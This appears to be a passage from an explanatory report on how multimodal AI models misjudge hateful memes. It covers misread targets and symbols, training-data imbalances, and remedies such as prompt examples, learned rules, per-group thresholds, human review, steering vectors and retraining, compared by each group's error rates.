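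An inaccurate interpretation can still lead to a correct verdict. One version of Hee and Lee's classifier received mPLUG-Owl's interpretations without the memes. It classified 68.2 per cent of a Hateful Memes test set correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent for a classifier that received only the memes. In the rainbow-flag example, words such as "mentally" and "ill" strongly influenced the verdict and were enough to signal hate, even though the interpretation applied them to the wrong people.

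Chowdhury and colleagues' study, from August 2026, sorts mistakes in the models' explanations into five types:

| Type of error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The prompt changes the reasoning | With worked examples in the prompt, LLaVA stopped recognising Nazi soldiers in a Holocaust joke |
| Right verdict, wrong reason | LLaVA flagged a misogynistic meme because of a phrase that wasn't in it |
| Misread context | The models missed that a joke mocked a child with cancer |
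| Oversensitivity to a keyword | LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" |
| Missed coded hate | Qwen2 and Claude 3 Haiku judged the "family trip in Mexico" meme harmless |

The categories overlap, since both the cancer joke and the Mexico meme depend on context that the models failed to use. The researchers don't report how common each type was. They mainly reviewed memes that the models had misclassified, which is a poor way to find correct verdicts with wrong reasons. An auditor would also need a random sample of correct verdicts to estimate how often those occur. Invented quotations are easier to find, because a program can check whether each phrase a model quotes appears in the meme's transcript.

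### Naming the wrong target

Hee and colleagues used HatReD to train several systems that predate chat models to explain hateful memes. One meme calls an elderly White man the face of terrorism in the United States. T5, a text-only system, generated an explanation that the meme vilified Muslims, and a system combining VisualBERT and RoBERTa named immigrants as the target. Both systems detected the accusation of terrorism but attached it to a group that isn't in the meme.

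T5 received an automatic caption instead of the picture, and the caption described the man as "senior" but not as White. When the researchers added "white" to the caption, T5 named the correct target. The original mistake therefore came from missing visual information, which T5 had probably filled in with a group that its training data linked to terrorism. This is only one example, and current chat models receive the picture directly. But an auditor can still test them in the same way, by supplying the fact that the description left out and checking whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, poor perception is unlikely to be the whole problem.

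Fluent writing did not mean that these systems had understood a meme. A combination of VisualBERT and GPT-2 scored 4.87 out of 5 for fluency and 2.28 for relevance, while human explanations scored 4.94 and 4.35. T5 had the highest relevance score of the systems, at 3.11.

Zhong and Baghel found similar mistakes, also politely worded, in LLaVA's explanations. One meme shows people running from a bomb labelled "Democracy". LLaVA described them as runners in a race, united by a shared purpose, and treated "democracy" as a positive reference to working together. A toxicity filter is unlikely to flag such positive wording. The researchers class this as bias because the model relied on a common visual pattern and the usual positive sense of a word. This definition of "bias" is much broader than unequal treatment of social groups.

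Zhong and Baghel also found that extra information could improve or worsen a model's explanation. Adding the text of a satirical meme about American foreign policy corrected one explanation. In another case, LLaVA wrongly captioned a meme as showing a man hitting a sign with a hammer. When the prompt included that caption, the model built its explanation around the hammer. They checked only 10 or 20 memes from each collection by hand, and chose some because an automatic test had flagged them. The examples therefore show how mistakes arise, but not how common they are.

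### Hate symbols

A symbol can have an innocent history and a hateful current use, so a description may be correct and still mislead. In an early example from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), GPT-4V identified the historical meaning of the Templar Cross, which medieval crusaders wore, but not its modern meaning in the United States, where hate groups have adopted it. OpenAI also reported that the model refused to answer some questions about hate symbols and extremist content but answered others.

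This is a report on a 2023 model and gives no error rate, so it can't show how well current models read symbols. A proper test would show the model each symbol in several settings, such as a museum, a history lesson and an extremist rally. The auditor would check whether the model gives both meanings and identifies which one fits the picture. A model that always mentions the hateful meaning would do well on rally images but badly on museum images, so a test that used only extremist images would miss the problem.

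### Training data as a possible cause

The text that accompanies pictures on the web is a likely source of these associations. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of about 400 million captioned images that many researchers have used to train models. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the images, then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words.

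Images of Middle Eastern people were about three times as common among those with such captions as in the whole collection. Images of Black people were 51 per cent more common, images of men 57 per cent more common, and images of White people 22 per cent less common. Captions for Middle Eastern people were also the most likely to have a negative tone. These figures depend on a classifier's judgement of people's appearance. On a sample of images, the classifier agreed with human annotators about race only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.64), though the annotators agreed with each other hardly any better (0.65).

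The researchers then tested whether imbalances in the data predict a model's associations. For thousands of words such as "sailor" and "client", they measured how often the matching images showed women, and how strongly CLIP associated the word with pictures of women. A straight-line fit between the two measures accounted for roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the variation between words, and did about as well for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared with pictures of people who weren't White.

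Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of a different, larger LAION collection, yet the imbalances in LAION-400M predicted its associations just as well. These imbalances may reflect patterns found across the web, so the fit doesn't show that LAION-400M itself caused 60 to 70 per cent of the bias. Unlike CLIP and Stable Diffusion, chat models write descriptions, and their wording depends on their language model and later training as well as on the images they have learned from.

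The orange-jumpsuit results fit this broader explanation. mPLUG-Owl, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP were trained partly on images from LAION-400M. LLaVA was not, but its list for the Black man also contained crime words, so LAION-400M can't be the only cause. LLaVA's image encoder was a version of CLIP trained on other web images, which may contain similar associations.

Proving that the training captions cause models to describe groups differently would take an experiment. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on the original captions and one on a version in which crime words are equally common for every group, then compare how the two describe the same memes. If the difference between groups were smaller in the second model, the captions would be at least partly responsible.

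## Reducing differences between groups

An auditor who finds a difference between groups can try to reduce it by changing the prompt, the way the platform uses the verdicts, or the model itself. A change can raise the average score and still leave one group worse off, so the auditor should compare each group's false positive and false negative rates before and after the change.

The best remedy also depends on the cause. Most of GLM's false alarms about Black people in Wang and Song's test involved reclaimed slurs, so an exception for those slurs would probably help more than making the model more lenient overall.

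### Worked examples in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to show the model a few labelled memes. In their study of native memes, Wang and colleagues asked two native speakers of each language to choose a typical meme for each label. They included these memes in the prompt, each with its label and a short reason for it. With native-language prompts, these examples raised GPT-4o mini's average macro-F1 from 0.553 to 0.656.

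About two thirds of that gain comes from Arabic, where the native-language prompt had caused many false alarms. With English prompts, the examples raised the average only from 0.621 to 0.657. The error rates with native-language prompts also show a less consistent improvement than the average:

| Language | False positive rate: no examples | With examples | False negative rate: no examples | With examples |
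| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 57% | 10% | 7% | 36% |
| Bengali | 17% | 10% | 60% | 74% |
| English | 29% | 26% | 36% | 31% |
| Italian | 6% | 13% | 38% | 48% |
| Spanish | 11% | 8% | 54% | 43% |

(The table leaves out German because its test was so small.)

In Arabic, the examples made GPT-4o mini flag far fewer harmless memes but miss five times as many hateful ones. Its score still improved because 87 per cent of the Arabic memes are harmless. In Bengali, the model missed most hateful memes without examples and even more with them. In Italian, both error rates rose.

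Examples also lowered other models' scores in some languages. With English prompts, Llama 4 Maverick's score on Italian memes fell from 0.733 to 0.605 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.676 to 0.582.

Wang and colleagues describe the examples as a cultural intervention, but GPT-4o mini's score on English memes also rose, by 0.081. The examples may only have shown the model each dataset's threshold for labelling memes. Comparing them with examples from another culture would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers also used only one fixed set of examples per language, and a different set might give different results.

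Adding many more examples improved results only slightly on FBHM. Bhaskar and colleagues put 32 labelled memes in the prompt, which made each request to an open model about 28 times as long. GPT-5-mini's macro-F1 rose from 50.2 to 52.7 and GPT-4.1-mini's from 52.4 to 55.2. Judging by the published scores, GPT-4.1-mini caught 79 per cent of the hateful memes instead of 65, but also flagged 69 per cent of the harmless ones instead of 60.

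Text may be a cheaper source of examples. *Bridging Modalities* (2024) found that hateful and harmless text posts worked better than memes as examples for judging memes.

### Written rules

A platform can also add rules for cases that its general policy leaves unclear. Another option is to ask the model to reason step by step, but this brought only limited improvement on reclaimed slurs in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024).

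*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested a way to learn rules from a model's mistakes on text posts. A large model reads the errors that a smaller one makes on a few hundred labelled posts and writes about ten rules, each stating when it does not apply. The smaller model checks the exceptions before the rules that define violations, and cites the rule it used. A program counts how many errors each rule corrects and how many correct verdicts it overturns, then keeps, rewrites or removes the rule.

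Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's macro-F1 on 500 posts rose from 58.9 to 68.4 with rules from Gemini 4 Argon, and to 66.5 with rules from Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often it labelled non-hateful posts as hate speech:

| Group mentioned | Non-hateful posts | Policy only | With Gemini's rules | With Claude's rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 23 | 60.9% | 34.8% | 60.9% |
| Muslims | 19 | 57.9% | 21.1% | 21.1% |
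| Gay people | 29 | 31.0% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Jewish people | 11 | 81.8% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Women | 29 | 13.8% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Refugees | 17 | 23.5% | 0% | 5.9% |
| All eight groups | 137 | 40.9% | 16.8% | 26.3% |

(The total includes small samples for Arabs and White people.)

Gemini's rules reduced false alarms for every group in the table, but the gap between posts about Jewish people and posts about women only narrowed from 68 points to 64. Claude's rules gave nearly the same average score but did not reduce false alarms for posts about Black people.

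On a second dataset, the rules raised macro-F1 from 69.5 to 73.7 but also raised the false positive rate for posts mentioning the tracked groups from 7.4 to 18.5 per cent. The model had mostly been missing hate in this dataset, so most of the new rules were meant to catch more of it. The method also allows false positives to rise by up to ten points when choosing rules. The rise is only three more posts out of 27, so its true size is very uncertain.

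Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, also had too few clips to reliably compare a TikTok video classifier's errors across languages. Only 12 of the 790 test clips were harmless clips whose language the software could not identify. The classifier wrongly flagged two of those 12 and four of 46 harmless English clips, a gap of 8 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. A remedy that corrected just one of the two errors would halve the false positive rate for clips in unidentified languages.

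The classifier's input showed stronger evidence of unequal treatment. The classifier read only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's speech and on-screen text, and this limit removed more from Vietnamese clips than from English ones. Raising such a limit is a simple remedy to test before changing the model.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A platform can choose the threshold a model's score must reach before a post is removed. A threshold that works well overall can fail badly for one group. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Google's Perspective service correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including a text whose writer was glad to be gay. The researchers suspected their shared thresholds were responsible.

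Changing a threshold that applies to all groups may not remove the difference between them. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model wrongly flagged posts in African American English more often than posts in Standard American English at almost every threshold.

Separate thresholds can make one error rate equal, but they can also widen the gap in the other. In this invented example, a model scores 100 hateful and 100 harmless memes about each of two groups:

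| Score needed for a "hateful" verdict | H: false negative rate | H: false positive rate | I: false negative rate | I: false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 for both groups | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.5 for H, 0.7 for I | 20% | 10% | 45% | 10% |

The higher threshold for group I makes the false positive rates equal, but the model misses more than twice as much hate against group I as against group H. This happens because its scores distinguish hateful memes from harmless ones less well for group I. Setting a threshold for each group works much better when a model scores everything about one group too high. If the model added 0.2 to every score for group I, raising that group's threshold by 0.2 would correct both error rates.

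In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tried separate thresholds with a small text classifier. The classifier's error rate was 19.9 points higher for comments mentioning White people than for comments mentioning no group, and the new threshold reduced the gap only to 19.7. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points, though that increase amounts to only about five of the 247 comments. Surana attributes these results to the classifier giving a few harmless comments such high scores that no threshold could separate them from toxic ones.

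A platform also has to know which group a meme is about before it can choose the threshold. If the model identifies the wrong target, as mPLUG-Owl did with the rainbow-flag meme, the platform will apply the wrong threshold. Thresholds can't be used with a chat model that returns only a label, because it gives no score.

### Human review

Reviewers can correct mistakes only in the memes they see. If they checked every flagged meme in the second row of the table above, they could correct the 10 false alarms about I but would not see the 45 hateful memes that the model missed.

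If the platform has reviewers, it might do better to use 0.5 for both groups. The model would then miss only 20 hateful memes about I, and reviewers could clear the 30 false alarms. But harmless memes about I would still wait for review three times as often as those about H.

To find the remaining misses, reviewers need to check random samples of the memes the model passed, separately for each group. This takes a lot of work. If one passed meme in 100 is hateful, reviewers will read about 100 memes for each miss they find.

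Platforms can save effort by sending reviewers only the items on which the model is least confident, but this helps some groups much more than others. When reviewers judged the fifth of comments on which Surana's classifier was least confident, its error rate on the rest was 1.26 per cent, compared with 5.35 per cent on all the comments. The gap for comments mentioning Muslims fell from 9.3 points to 0.8, but the gap for comments mentioning White people was still 13.5 points. The classifier was confident in many of its errors on comments mentioning White people, so reviewers would not have received them.

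Reviewers bring their own judgements too. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) simulated panels of 20 moderators and found that gaps in representation on the panels left some groups less protected than others from comments they considered toxic.

### Steering vectors

A more invasive remedy changes the model's internal calculations while leaving its weights, the numbers it learned in training, as they were. A model processes a meme in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Bhaskar and colleagues added a learned list, or steering vector, to the hidden state at every layer:

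h′ = h + c · α · v

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the steering vector and α is a learned number that sets the vector's strength in that layer. The researchers chose c, the overall strength, after training. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, this method adds about 131,000 learned numbers to the billions already in the model.

They trained the vectors on the 500 memes that they had kept out of the test. For each meme, they first gave the unsteered model 32 random labelled examples and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first token of its answer. They then gave the steered model the meme without examples and adjusted v and α to reduce this loss:

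loss = KL(answer with examples ‖ steered answer) − 0.5 × log(probability of the correct label)

KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they match. The first term therefore pulls the steered model towards the answers it gives with examples, and the second pulls it towards the reference labels. Suppose the correct label is "hateful", and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 with examples and 0.5 when steered. The first term is then about 0.02 and the second about 0.35, so the label has much more influence.

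The labels probably account for most of the improvement. Qwen3 scored 48.7 with 32 examples in the prompt, so copying those answers could not have raised its score to 72.8. Light fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trainable weights, raised its score only from 46.0 to 46.6 with the same 500 memes, but the researchers used a low learning rate for that method, which may have limited the gain.

The table shows the results on FBHM's 4,500 test memes. The shares of memes flagged are again calculated from the published scores.

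| Model | Macro-F1: before | After | Hateful memes flagged: before | After | Harmless memes flagged: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.0 | 72.8 | 71% | 83% | 78% | 38% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.5 | 58.1 | 97% | 74% | 98% | 58% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 46.8 | 52.5 | 75% | 98% | 80% | 86% |

With steering, only Qwen3 greatly reduced both missed hateful memes and false alarms, and it still flagged more than a third of the harmless memes. Pixtral no longer flagged almost every meme, but it missed more of the hateful ones. InternVL's higher macro-F1 is misleading because steering made it flag nearly every meme, including more of the harmless ones.

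Bhaskar and colleagues describe the result as "truly unbiased", based on a chart of Qwen3's macro-F1 for each target group. The scores rose from around 40–50 to around 70–80 for all ten groups. That is good evidence that every group benefited, but a model can make different errors on two groups and still have similar macro-F1 scores for both. On FBHM's mix of memes, a model scores 74 if it catches 90 per cent of the hateful memes about a group and wrongly flags 44 per cent of the harmless ones, or if it catches 78 per cent and wrongly flags 28 per cent. The chart also covers only Qwen3, so it can't show whether steering treated the groups equally in Pixtral or InternVL.

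The test data was also similar to the training data, with different base memes but the same ten groups and 25 rhetorical forms. Training on eight groups and testing on the other two, with some rhetorical forms also held back, would show whether the vectors help with hate that involves unfamiliar groups and rhetorical forms.

The researchers chose c for FBHM using the same 500 memes they had trained on, and chose it separately for Hateful Memes and MAMI. A platform receives all kinds of memes together, so it would have to use one value. Even with a value chosen for MAMI, InternVL's macro-F1 on that dataset fell from 74 to 68.

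Steering also requires access to a model's hidden states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5-mini. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend that steered models assist human moderators instead of replacing them, partly because the steered Qwen3 still made mistakes on counterspeech memes that mocked a group's "haters".

### Retraining

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can correct associations that the model learned from unbalanced data. *Labels or Input?* (2025) proposes training detectors on copies of hateful memes that keep the picture but replace the caption with a neutral one. A detector that had mostly seen Anne Frank in hateful memes would then also learn from harmless memes with her picture.

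Balancing the training data across groups can reduce the disparity in one type of error while the disparity in another grows. In one of the text classifier tests in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), the measured disparity in false negatives fell from 12.0 to 5.4 after balancing, but the disparity in false positives rose from almost zero to 1.7.

Surana grouped training comments by which group they mentioned and whether they were toxic, then gave more weight to comments from the smaller categories. For all eight groups, the classifier became better at ranking harmless comments that mentioned the group below toxic comments that mentioned no group. But when it labelled comments as toxic or not, the extra error for comments mentioning Black people rose from 16.7 to 22.8 points, while the extra error for comments mentioning gay and lesbian people fell from 16.5 to 12.6.

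Retraining also raised the share of harmless comments mentioning White people that scored above 0.9, from 0.5 to 10.4 per cent. A platform that automatically removed everything above that score would take down about one in ten of those comments, compared with one in 200 before retraining.
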